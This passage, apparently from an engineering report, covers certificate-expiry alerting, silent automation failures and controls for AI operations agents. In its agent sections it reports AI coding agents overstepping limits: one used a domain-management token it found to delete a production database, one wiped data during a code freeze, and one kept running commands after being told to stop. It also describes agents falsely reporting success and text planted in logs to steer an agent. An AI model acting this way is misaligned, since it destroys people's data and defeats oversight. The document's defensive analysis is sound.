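The right time for a warning depends on the renewal schedule. If a program renews a certificate after two thirds of its life, a working site never presents one with less than about a third of its life left. If less than that remains, after allowing a day or two for retries, something has gone wrong. For a 90-day certificate, the warning should come when just under 30 days remain.

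Teams that warn 30 days before expiry will have to lower that figure as certificate lifetimes get shorter. If a team keeps its 30-day warning after moving to 47-day certificates, the warning will fire on day 17 for every healthy certificate, two weeks before renewal is due on day 31. The alarm will be on almost half the time, and the team will learn to ignore it. A warning 12 or 14 days before expiry avoids this and still leaves enough time for a repair.

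### Alerting on silence

Many alerts fire only when a program reports an error, so they miss a stopped scheduler. The remedy is to expect regular news of success and raise an alert when it fails to arrive. For certificates it could work like this:

1. The renewal program runs every day, even when no renewal is due.
2. After each run, the outcome check connects to the site and confirms that the certificate is healthy.
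3. If it is, the check sends a short message to a separate monitoring service.
4. That service expects a message at least every 26 hours, say, and alerts a person when one is late.

A stopped scheduler, a crashed program, a deleted password and a broken network link all stop the message from arriving, so an alert for a missing message catches them without anyone having to foresee each cause. It also raises some false alarms, because the message can go missing when the site is fine. With two weeks of slack, the alert can wait until working hours, so a false alarm causes little disruption.

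The message must come after the outcome check. If the renewal program sends it on finishing, a failure like Zendesk's, in which the program did finish, will still go unnoticed. Each site should also have its own message, because one daily message for a thousand certificates can keep arriving while a few of them are failing.

The monitoring service can also stop, and the lack of alerts can then be mistaken for a lack of problems. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a watchdog program that was supposed to detect failures elsewhere in an AI agent system but was down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. Wu fixed this by having the watchdog update a file regularly and an independent job check the file's age. The second monitor can also fail, but if the two run on separate infrastructure and check each other, a failure will go unnoticed only if both stop at the same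 time.

Alarms also should not depend on the service they watch. In another of Wu's cases, the gateway that carried the agent system's messages went down, and three alarms failed to reach anyone. A quiet-hours filter blocked one, even on the emergency channel. Another program wrote a warning to its log but alerted nobody, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. Wu now sends alerts about the gateway by a route that does not depend on it.

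The only way to be sure that an alert works is to cause the fault it should detect. For every new check, Wu breaks something on purpose and confirms that the check reports it. One check reported nothing, which exposed 67 checks that had been passing for months without running any code. An operator can test a certificate alert by keeping an expired certificate on a harmless test address and confirming, every month and after every change to how traffic reaches the site, that the alert reaches a person. The company whose monitor broke in 2021 could have discovered the failure this way on the day it moved its traffic.

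### Owners, absent staff and forgotten certificates

Each certificate needs a named owner. A shared mailbox or chat group is a poor substitute, because everyone who reads it can assume somebody else will act. The owner also needs a deputy with the same permissions. Otherwise an alert may reach someone who can see the problem but can't fix it, as happened to Bazel's staff for part of 26 December.

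If the owner does not respond, the alert should escalate automatically. For a 47-day certificate, a reasonable plan might open a ticket for the owner 14 days before expiry, notify the deputy if nobody has acknowledged it after two working days, and phone the person on call at seven days before expiry. At three days, the alert should go to someone with the authority to call in staff who are on holiday. The early steps give staff a chance to fix routine faults without anyone being woken at night.

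Bazel's new check files a GitHub issue when a certificate is near expiry. That's a sensible way to warn the team weeks ahead, provided somebody reads the issues. It would be too slow for reporting an outage, because on 26 December more than three hours passed before a team member saw the user's GitHub report. The team is also looking into a program that would test whether people can reach its sites.

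EngFlow suggests scheduling renewals to avoid major holidays. This is easy enough with 90-day certificates, but a 47-day certificate needs renewing about once a month, which leaves about 16 days of slack. A two-week shutdown over Christmas could use up nearly all of it. A team with certificates that short needs either to arrange cover during holidays or to renew everything early in December and check the result before people leave.

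All of this protects only the certificates that the operator knows about. In April 2026, Google's Chrome browser stopped trusting an old root certificate, which other certificates relied on for their authority. Microsoft had moved most of its Microsoft 365 web services to an alternative in preparation, but "a small number were not fully addressed", according to Microsoft's *MO1281730* (2026). The resulting disruption lasted about 17 hours. It could have happened without any certificate expiring, so a check on end dates alone could have missed the problem.

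For each certificate, a useful inventory should therefore list the end date, the names it covers, every machine that uses it, the CA and root certificate behind it, how it renews, and who owns it. One of Hochstein's readers described a company where one team requested a renewal, another started it and a third approved it, and the certificates then went to servers, specialised appliances and outside vendors. Public certificate logs show which certificates exist but not where they went. Internal certificates may not appear in those logs, so the operator has to find them by scanning its own network.

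### How many outages to expect

Shorter certificate lifetimes mean more renewals that could fail silently and less time to notice a failure before the certificate expires. A rough calculation shows how much noticing these failures depends on alerts.

An operator with 1,000 47-day certificates that renews each one at two thirds of its life makes about 11,650 renewals a year. If one renewal in 1,000 fails silently and stays broken, that is about 11.7 silent failures a year. If the operator's alerts catch 95% of these in time, the other 5% would cause 11.7 × 0.05 = 0.58 outages a year, or about one every 20 months.

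The fourth column below gives this figure for each lifetime limit. The last column makes a less comfortable assumption, explained after the table.

| Maximum lifetime | Renewal slack | Silent failures a year | Outages a year if alerts fail independently | Outages a year if one failure in ten also disables its alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 133 days | 1.4 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 200 days | 67 days | 2.7 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
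| 100 days | 33 days | 5.5 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| 47 days | 16 days | 11.7 | 0.58 | 1.7 |

An operator with no alerts would have an outage for every silent failure, which comes to almost one a month with 47-day certificates. With the old 398-day certificates, the same operator would have had one or two a year. Some operators have probably lived with that, but the same habits will cause many more outages by 2029.

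The 5% stands for lasting problems in the alerts themselves, such as a dead monitor or a mailbox that nobody reads. Running the same broken check more often does not help with those. If the 5% were instead a separate chance of missing the fault each day, a daily check would almost never miss it for 16 days in a row.

Multiplying the two chances also assumes that renewals and alerts fail independently, but they often share a cause. A change in how traffic reaches a site can break both the renewal and the monitor. So can an expired password that both use, or the departure of the one engineer who looked after them. Suppose one silent failure in ten has a cause that also disables the alert. The chance of a missed alert is then 10% + (90% × 5%) = 14.5%, and expected outages almost triple. Moving the monitor to separate infrastructure with its own password and owner would then help more than improving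 the reliability of ordinary alerts from 95% to 99%.

Shared causes also make failures happen together. One deleted password might block hundreds of renewals in the same week. The average number of failures per year can stay the same while the operator goes years without an outage and then loses hundreds of sites at once, so a long quiet period is weak evidence that the system is safe.

Bazel's certificate covered multiple names, so a failed check on one could block renewal for all of them. If a certificate covers 20 names and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing its check, there is about a 2% chance that at least one fails and blocks renewal for all 20. With 20 separate certificates, the chance of at least one failure would be the same, but a failure would usually affect only one name. Separate certificates mean more renewals to watch, but that matters little if a program watches them.

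Less slack probably raises the 5% as well. If somebody finds and repairs a broken monitor after three weeks, the repair would still come in time for a 398-day certificate with 133 days of slack, but too late for one with 16 days.

### An agent's report is not an outcome check

A renewal program that fails usually leaves an error message or no message at all, but an AI agent can fail and still convincingly report success. For example, it might read a measurement from before the fault and report that the service has recovered. The operator still has to check whether users can use the service.

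Wu's study is one of the few detailed records of how automation fails unnoticed over time. It covers a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, uses models from eight providers and sends the results to its owner through chat apps. The system manages notes, news and research summaries rather than infrastructure, but it works unattended and reports on its own work, as an operations agent would. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu wrote full postmortems of 22 incidents in which something failed while all the automatic indicators looked healthy. The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days.

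| How the error stayed hidden | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live system behaved differently from the development machine | 1 | A chat app collapsed long messages at an undocumented length |
| The code relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Software dropped the error or removed its cause | 5 | An exhausted usage quota reached the owner only as "Bad Gateway" |
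| The system turned the error into false content | 4 | A model invented an industry crisis |
| Someone skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool gave false reassurance | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody added it to the schedule |

One malformed character in a web page caused a request to a model to fail, and a mistake in the logging code saved the error messages where the system expected research notes. A second model, asked to find common themes in the notes, wrote an analysis of an invented crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The owner received it as a routine digest. Every program had run as written, and no alert fired. The most important repair was to send diagnostic messages somewhere the next model would not read them.

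An operations agent that reads logs could make the same mistake. If an error page from a failed query ends up among the measurements, the agent may treat it as a symptom of the outage and base its diagnosis on it. The software that runs the queries should therefore mark failed ones and keep their error messages separate from the data.

In another incident, the model call for a weekly review kept failing, and a simple backup script filled the report with leftover headings. The script always recorded in a status file that a model had written the review. The reports looked plausible enough that the failure went unnoticed for weeks. A monitor that read the status file would have missed it every week too, because the failing job wrote that file.

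The 60-day failure concerned backups to an external drive. The operating system was blocking both the backup job and the diagnostic tools Wu was using to find out why. The tools returned nothing, and the system recorded this as normal. An operations agent with a missing permission could make the same mistake and report no errors in the logs. It should have to list each query it ran and the number of records returned, and separate software should flag any query that failed or was refused.

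Wu estimates that a person reading the system's output found about 70% of the silent failures. The system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks kept passing during most of the incidents. The comparison is partly circular, as Wu acknowledges, because the study left out failures that the tests caught early. Even so, reading the output found more of the failures studied than all the other methods combined. Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading it and does no programming during that time.

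The checks did prevent repeats. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the daily audit as it stood beforehand would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. The checks added afterwards would block at least half of the possible recurrences in 13 of the 15. So a large set of checks mostly protects against faults somebody has already seen. An outcome check can also detect a new kind of fault by its effect on users.

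Wu's numbers come from one system with one unusually attentive owner. Wu and an AI assistant classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and the same assistant helped to write the postmortems and draft the paper. The data exclude failures that nobody has noticed yet, so the longest time a failure went unnoticed may be more than 60 days. The percentages probably would not apply to a company's operations team, but the mechanisms probably would, because most of them come from ordinary scripts, schedules and permissions.

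A second model that reviews the agent's work is a useful addition to the weekly reading, but if it receives only the data the agent received, missing or corrupted data can mislead both. Wu tried a daily reviewer that criticised the previous day's output. It found real faults, including a fabrication, but it also had bugs of its own. Because of one bug, it received only part of the text and reported a truncation that had not happened.

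For repairs, the outcome check can be direct. In the earlier example of a payment service running out of memory, a separate program would make small test payments from outside the service and measure how long they take. The incident would stay open until those payments had been fast for, say, 30 minutes, regardless of what the agent reported. A restart that only hides the fault for an hour would pass this test, so the program should keep testing and reopen the incident if payments slow down again. The agent must not be able to change the test or its limits.

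An agent's decision to do nothing is harder to check. Suppose an agent closes 200 alerts a week as harmless and is wrong about two of them. If the mistakes affect users soon, outside tests of the service should reveal them. Mistakes about slower problems, such as backups that have stopped, may go unnoticed for months. The operator can have a person review a random sample of the closed alerts. Checking 20 of the 200 gives only a 19% chance of finding at least one of that week's mistakes, but over 13 weeks the chance of finding at least one rises to about 94%. Sampling is therefore useful for estimating how often the agent is wrong, but it will probably miss any particular mistake. Backups need their own check, such as a program that restores a file each week and raises an alert if the restored copy does not arrive.

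## Limiting what the agent can change

An outcome check detects a harmful change only after the agent has made it, which is too late to stop a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS. An agent with write access also needs limits that apply before its commands run. In three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, agents had more access than their work required, and nothing enforced the rules meant to restrain them.

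### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder's own account, describes what happened:

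1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch in staging. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of disk storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
2. To do so it needed an API token, a secret string that lets a program give Railway commands. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing domain names.
3. The agent sent Railway a single command to delete the volume. Railway's system accepted the token and did not ask for confirmation.
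4. The volume held the production database. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so PocketOS lost access to those too.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the mistake would have been easy to make because the command contained the volume's ID and did not name an environment.

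PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings, so Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover anything newer than the backup, though PocketOS was already running again with large gaps in its data.

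On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Hoodline (2026) reports that it came from off-site backups that Railway keeps for disasters. Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer got everything back, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full".

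Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane wrote that every token had full powers. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious. These tokens limit where a command can act, but apart from a login scheme for third-party apps, Abdelwahab describes nothing that would limit a token to one kind of command, such as changing domain names. If Crane needed to manage production domains, even a token restricted to production might have let the agent delete the production database.

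### Replit and Kiro

In July 2025, the coding service Replit deleted the contents of a customer's database without permission, as McLaughlin reported in *Rubrik Tests 'Undo Button' for Malfunctioning AI Agents*. Danilchenko adds in *AI Agent Guardrails That Work* that it happened during a code freeze, when nobody should change the software. Explain Analyze's *If Your Guardrail Is a Prompt, You Don't Have a Guardrail* describes what appears to be the same case. The agent had received eleven all-caps messages telling it not to touch production, and the customer lost 1,206 executives' accounts. The last two sources are blog posts by outsiders, so their details are less certain than the deletion itself.

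The third incident is disputed. In December 2025, one region in mainland China lost AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. It said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this outage and another involving AI tools were "small but entirely foreseeable". The technology news site GeekWire summarised the report and Amazon's response.

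Amazon blamed user error, a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It called the report of a second AWS outage entirely false, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon did not say in its statement whether Kiro deleted the environment.

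According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes. In this case it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

Both accounts can be true, because an agent can choose a bad action and a misconfigured role can allow it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage. But the comparison with other tools understates the risk, because most tools do only what somebody tells them to. An agent may use excess permissions that its operator never intended to use, as the agent at PocketOS did with a token for domain names.

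### Why written rules were not enough

In each case, a rule or procedure should have prevented the deletion, but the agent's permissions allowed it. The Kiro row relies on the press reports.

| Incident | Rule that nothing enforced | Control that would have stopped the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked | A token that could change only domain names |
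| Replit | A code freeze and repeated orders not to touch production | A database login that could not write to production |
| Kiro | Approval by two people | A separate role for the agent, without permission to delete the environment |

The rules at PocketOS and Replit were instructions to the model. Amazon's normal process required Kiro to get approval, but the operator's permissions apparently let the agent bypass this requirement.

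Written rules also have gaps. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive "git commands". Git is a program for tracking changes to code, and deleting a volume through Railway is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover it, although the intention was obvious.

A model may also break a rule that clearly applies. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. Instructions are still worth writing because they probably reduce the number of bad requests. But they can't rule them out, so the system that receives the requests has to be able to refuse them.

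### Separate identities and narrow credentials

An agent should have its own account, which no person or other program uses. The operator can then give it fewer permissions than an engineer has, see in the logs which changes it made, and cut off its access without locking anyone else out. AWS does this in its DevOps Agent, with separate roles for the agent and for the people who read its findings.

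A separate identity would not have been enough at PocketOS, because the agent found another credential. An agent therefore needs to run somewhere that contains no credentials but its own, such as an isolated container, with the company's passwords in a store it cannot read. The company also needs to search existing code for forgotten tokens before giving the agent access to it.

The agent's own credential should be limited to specific operations on specific resources in one environment, and it should expire soon. If Crane's token had lasted 15 minutes, it would almost certainly have expired before the agent found it. A short lifetime gives little protection while the token is valid, though, because a deletion takes only seconds.

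Access should be read-only unless somebody has a reason to widen it. AWS advises customers to grant its agent only read permissions, limited to particular resources where possible. AWS can also restrict the agent to certain parts of a Kubernetes cluster without giving it a long-lived credential.

Read-only access is safer than write access, but it can still cause harm. An agent that reads a file containing a password can use that password. Logs can also contain text that an attacker has written to influence the agent. For example, someone could send a website a request containing the words "delete the old database", and the agent would read them in the log while investigating. Zhao and colleagues recommend treating such data as untrusted and keeping it separate from the agent's instructions.

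### A checking layer between the agent and the platform

Narrow credentials limit what the agent can do but do not show whether a particular change is sensible. Zhao and colleagues propose checking this with a broker, a program that sits between the agent and the platform. It checks each request against the operator's policy, removes secrets from the data it returns, enforces spending limits and keeps a record. In the safest version, the broker holds the credentials for making changes and the agent never sees them.

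A broker can check requests more easily if the agent chooses from typed actions instead of writing commands. A typed action is a named operation with a fixed set of inputs, such as "restart service", which needs the service's name and its environment. A general command line accepts almost any text, so the broker would have to work out what an unfamiliar command might do. The operator can also leave "delete volume" off the list of typed actions so that the agent can't request it.

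Railway now encourages agents to connect through a server that works in a similar way. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the agent receives a short-lived token and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's conclusion that an agent therefore cannot "go rogue" is too strong, because an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. A checking layer also protects the platform only if the agent has no other way in. An agent with a command line can bypass the server if it finds an old token, much as the PocketOS agent bypassed the safeguards in Railway's dashboard.

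Before a risky change, the broker should do a dry run, which works out the effects without making the change. For a deletion, it could list the data that would be lost, the services using it and any separate backups. A dry run can miss effects that the platform has no record of, such as those on a monthly report that reads the database from another company's system. Its results also go out of date if the system changes before the real command runs.

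Irreversible actions should need approval from someone other than the engineer who gave the agent its task. The approver should see the dry run, and the approval should cover only the exact request shown. AWS's agent partly works this way. The *ApprovalAction* page of AWS's technical documentation describes an identifier that links each decision to one paused action.

The agent must not be able to give the approval itself. Crane suggests requiring the user to type the volume's name, or to confirm by text message or email. Typing the name would help a careless person but wouldn't stop an agent, which can type it too. A message to someone's phone is safer, as long as the agent can't read or answer it. Approval also does little good if people grant it without reading the request.

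### One deletion request, step by step

Suppose a company has all of these controls, and an agent working in staging decides to delete a volume.

1. The agent looks for a credential that would let it delete the volume directly. It finds none, because its container holds only its own read-only credential.
2. It sends the broker a typed request containing the volume's ID, the environment (staging) and the reason for the deletion.
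3. The broker looks up the ID in the platform's records instead of relying on the environment the agent named. If the volume belongs to production, the broker refuses the request and alerts the engineer. The PocketOS deletion would have stopped here.
4. If the volume does belong to staging, the broker does a dry run. It reports that the deletion would remove 40 gigabytes of data, that a program wrote to the volume eleven minutes ago, and that no separate backup exists.
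5. A second engineer receives this report by phone. The recent write suggests that someone is using the volume, so the engineer asks the team and learns that a colleague is running a test. The colleague finishes the test and the engineer approves the deletion.
6. The broker checks the volume again. If anything important has changed since the approval, it asks for a new one.
7. The broker obtains a credential that can delete only this volume and expires after five minutes. It deletes the volume, preferably with a delay before the data is gone for good, and records who requested and approved the deletion.

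No single layer catches every mistake. If someone had wrongly labelled a production volume as staging, the check in step 3 would have let the request through. The dry run might still have revealed the mistake by showing customers' traffic, but only if it examined what the volume was doing as well as its label.

The same checks are useful for commands that people run. Amazon describes an outage of its online shop in which an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says its systems let the engineer's mistake have a broader impact than it should have. The AI tool didn't need write access to contribute to this outage, because the engineer already had it.

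### How AOI separates reading from writing

In *AOI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an operations agent from several parts with different permissions. The Observer plans the investigation but cannot run commands. The Probe runs read-only commands for up to five rounds at a time. The Executor makes changes, but only with commands that match one of 47 allowed patterns. The Compressor shortens the results before the Observer reads them.

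Yang and colleagues tested AOI on AIOpsLab, a set of 86 practice incidents in three applications. In 13 of the incidents, the agent had to repair the fault as well as find it. The table shows results from single runs. The reference agent is a simple one supplied with AIOpsLab, and STRATUS is another multi-agent system.

| Model and agent | All 86 tasks solved | 13 repair tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
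| GPT-4o-mini, reference agent | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, STRATUS | 43.0% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, AOI | 58.1% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reference agent | 57.0% | 76.9% |

The authors attribute much of AOI's advantage to its separation of reading and writing, because an agent that investigates first is less likely to make the fault worse with a hasty repair. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect. AOI also manages its memory differently from the other systems, and Zhao and colleagues describe STRATUS as separating its read-only agents from its repair agent too. AOI solved seven of the repair tasks with GPT-4o-mini, while the simple agent solved ten with the stronger Claude model. These models are well behind current models.

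The results show that an agent under these restrictions can still outperform less restricted agents that use the same model. The scores count solved tasks, not harmful actions, so they do not measure how much safer the restricted agent is.

One of the paper's examples also shows a weakness of approving commands by pattern. Several databases could not start because a storage setting was missing. AOI restored the setting, deleted the databases' stuck storage claims (requests for disk space) and restarted the applications. All 12 components had recovered after 19 minutes. The example shows no human approval before the deletion.

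Deleting the claims was probably harmless here, because they were still waiting for storage and had no data attached. But with some settings, deleting a claim that is in use can destroy the data behind it. The command looks the same in both cases, so a pattern that allows one also allows the other. A typed action could require the claim to be unused, and the broker could check this before running it.

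### What current products allow by default

AWS DevOps Agent, also called AWS Ops Agent in AWS's newest documentation, could originally only investigate and propose repairs. Since 25 August 2026 it has also been able to make changes, but this is off by default, according to AWS's *What's new* (2026). The agent can also write and run its own code during an investigation. That code runs in an isolated environment, and a proxy limits its calls to AWS to read-only operations.

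Before the agent can make changes, an administrator has to register a role for it and then switch the feature on. The ready-made role uses AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), which allows nearly every action on every resource, except in nine services that mostly manage identities, accounts and credentials.

AWS calls this role a ceiling, because several further limits apply to each change. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, explains them with quotations from AWS's guide:

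- An operator must approve every change.
- The agent then receives a temporary credential that covers only the approved operation and resources.
- The operation must be on a list that AWS maintains.
- The agent refuses to delete resources such as servers, storage and databases, even if the role permits it and the operator approves. AWS wants people to do this with their own credentials.

Takayama tried the feature on two practice faults. In one, a missing firewall rule stopped an application from reaching its database. The agent proposed restoring the rule but could not, because that operation was not on AWS's list. In the other, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval, and after Takayama gave it, added the route and got the application working again.

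These limits are strict, but most of them depend on AWS's software working correctly. If a fault in that software produced a credential that was too broad, the ready-made role would block very little. An operator can reduce this risk by writing a narrower role that permits only the repairs the team expects to need. AWS would then block any other action, even an approved one.

Other products have different defaults. Railway's own agent prepares destructive changes for the user to review before they take effect, according to Abdelwahab. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent runs incident response plans in autonomous mode by default.

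Products can also gain new powers after a company has approved them. In November, AWS expanded the changes its agent can make in outside services such as GitHub and PagerDuty. AWS's *Document history* (2026) shows that in December it documented repair plans that run one stage at a time and that a user can stop or roll back. An operator should therefore review the agent's permissions after major updates as well as at the start.

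### Do tight limits make the agent too slow?

A common objection to these controls is that they remove the speed that made the agent worth using. If an engineer has to wake up to approve a repair, the agent may save little time compared with one that only sends an alert.

This objection is weaker for the investigation than for the repair. An agent with read-only access can search logs and compare explanations without waiting for approval. If it finds a cause in five minutes that would take an engineer 40, the team still saves 30 minutes after a five-minute wait for someone to approve the repair. Speed also mattered little in the PocketOS case, because the agent was doing a routine task in staging.

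For the repair, the delay is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm. Suppose approval takes *W* minutes on average, and a reviewer stops a harmful request in a fraction *q* of cases. If each of those requests would have done harm equal to *H* minutes of outage, approval saves time overall when

*qH* > *W*.

If a wrong restart wastes 10 minutes, a 10-minute approval cannot save time, even if the reviewer catches every mistake. A wrong deletion might take three days (4,320 minutes) to undo, roughly the time it took PocketOS to get its data back. A 10-minute approval is then worthwhile if the reviewer stops a harmful deletion more than once in about 430 requests. This calculation treats the three days as a full outage, which overstates the harm to PocketOS, but even at a tenth of that harm, approval would be worthwhile if the reviewer stopped more than one harmful deletion in about 43 requests.

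The operator can approve some reversible repairs in advance, such as restarting one of several identical servers, and require a second person only for changes that are hard to undo. The agent could then make the approved repairs overnight without waking anyone. The broker should still limit how often it does so, because restarting one server is harmless but restarting all of them in a row may not be.

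The objection is stronger when the agent finds a correct repair that its permissions don't cover, as with Takayama's firewall rule. An engineer then has to make the change by hand, and the delay could be long if nobody is available. Wider permissions would avoid this delay but allow more mistakes, so a better response is to review refused requests every month. If engineers keep making the same change by hand exactly as the agent proposed it, the operator can add that one action to the list, with limits on where and how often the agent may use it.

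## Releasing changes in stages and undoing them

An agent with narrow permissions can still make a permitted change that is wrong. Operators limit the damage by applying a change to a small part of the system first and keeping a way to reverse it. In 2025, Google and Cloudflare did this for new code but not for some of their configuration, and both had worldwide outages as a result.

### Google Cloud on 12 June 2025

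Every request a program sends to Google Cloud passes through Service Control, which checks that the customer has permission and has not exceeded its quota. Service Control runs separately in each region, but it reads its policies from a database that copies every change to all regions almost instantly. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status notice from a Google customer, reproduces Google's incident report.

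On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released the code region by region. The faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived. None did during the release, so the new version looked healthy everywhere. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database and reached every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control kept crashing and restarting worldwide. The outage spread to other companies, including OpenAI and Shopify, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

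Google had released the code in stages, but not the data the code would read. It had also released the new check without a feature flag, a setting that would have let it switch the check on gradually, starting with internal projects. Google says a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

The check did have an emergency off-switch, which Google calls a red button. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the switch ready after about 25 and finished applying it within 40. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) calls it odd that a feature would have an off-switch but no flag, because companies usually build off-switches on top of flags.

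The outage continued in some regions after engineers turned off the check. In the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all depended on. Google had not programmed them to wait for random, increasing intervals between attempts. Engineers had to slow the restarts down, and one region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover. A rollback is a large change too, so it may need to happen in stages.

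Google promised to copy policy data in steps, with enough time between them to detect faults, and to require a flag for every change to its critical programs.

### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and helps them block bots. Its bot detection model scores each request using a list of traits, or features, stored in a file. Bots change tactics quickly, so a program builds a new version of the file from a database every few minutes and sends it to every machine at once.

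On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare staff were changing permissions on that database one part at a time (Cloudflare, 2025). The change made a second set of tables visible to the query that builds the file, so the query returned many features twice. Cloudflare's machines normally used about 60 features and had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software that handles customers' traffic crashed trying to load it.

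The gradual change to the database made the outage harder to diagnose. Every five minutes the program produced a good or a bad file, depending on which part of the database ran the query, so the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down too.

The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC. Engineers started working to restore an earlier file at 13:37, and at 14:24 they stopped the program that was sending out new files. They tested an old file, sent it everywhere by 14:30 and restarted the traffic software. The remaining services took until 17:06 to recover.

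Engineers took just over two hours to identify the file as the trigger, and another 53 minutes to get a good one onto every machine. Cloudflare stopped the program before restoring the old file. If it had left the program running, the next bad file would have replaced the restored one within five minutes. An operator who reverses an agent's change should likewise stop the agent first, or it may make the same change again.

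### The second Cloudflare outage

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was protecting its customers against a security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. It needed its firewall to examine more of each incoming request, and began releasing that change gradually. Staff then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger requests. They did not need the tool at the time, so they turned it off through a different system, which reaches every server within seconds.

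Nobody had used that off-switch on this type of firewall rule before, and using it triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. Cloudflare (2025) reports that about 28% of the web traffic it serves failed for 25 minutes on 5 December. Automatic alerts fired three minutes after the change. Staff reversed it at 09:11, and all traffic was back to normal a minute later. The fast system made the change dangerous, but it also helped staff undo it quickly.

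The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare's latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* treats the December outage as a repeat of November's mistake. Cloudflare had promised staged configuration releases after the November outage but had not finished building them. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) draws a different lesson, that every safety feature adds complexity and so can fail in new ways. The post still strongly favours off-switches, and the sensible response is to test them on every type of rule they might have to disable.

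The staff involved had a slow, staged route and a fast one, and they chose the fast one for a change that looked harmless. An agent could easily make the same choice. It is safer to give the agent only the staged route and reserve the fast one for people and for rollbacks that people have tested.

### What Cloudflare has delivered since

In December 2025, Cloudflare announced that configuration changes would go through the process it already used for software releases. Each team defines how to tell whether a release is healthy, how quickly to widen it and what to do if it fails. Releases go first to Cloudflare's employees and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans. If a release proves unhealthy at any step, the system reverses it automatically.

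Cloudflare aimed to finish this work by the end of March 2026, and its *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, reports that the work is complete. A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes and releases them gradually, with monitoring and automatic rollback. It can handle both a data file like November's and a setting like December's. If a machine now receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the last good one. If it has no good file, it lets traffic through without the feature that uses the file.

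This would probably have contained both outages, because both faults produced errors almost immediately. The only evidence is still Cloudflare's own account, and the company says that changes go out gradually "in most cases", so exceptions remain. Some may be justified, such as an urgent block on an attacker. Operators should record any exceptions they keep and give each one an owner, because an exception that looked harmless caused the December outage.

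### Two releases whose stages did not help

At DFINITY and Let's Encrypt, staff did apply the change in stages, but a fault still took down the whole service.

A DFINITY upgrade left the 20 machines that connect users to its Internet Computer network unable to load their certificates. DFINITY spread the upgrade over a day, and its release software paused after the first machine until that machine had no active alerts. But DFINITY had no alert for a machine that could not accept connections, so the software continued the upgrade.

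Users did not notice either, because traffic moved automatically to machines that still ran the old version. The service failed only when the last of those received the upgrade. DFINITY then rolled back five machines and then the other fifteen, and each batch needed its own proposal to the network's governance system. It has since added alerts that fire if fewer than three machines look healthy or more than ten receive no traffic for some time. It was also considering upgrading one or two machines first and watching them for 24 hours.

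At Let's Encrypt, the new network setting was correct, but the command that applied it left the host machines disconnected. Staff stopped after running it on a third of the production machines. They had not tried the command in the test environment, because the machines there already had the new setting.

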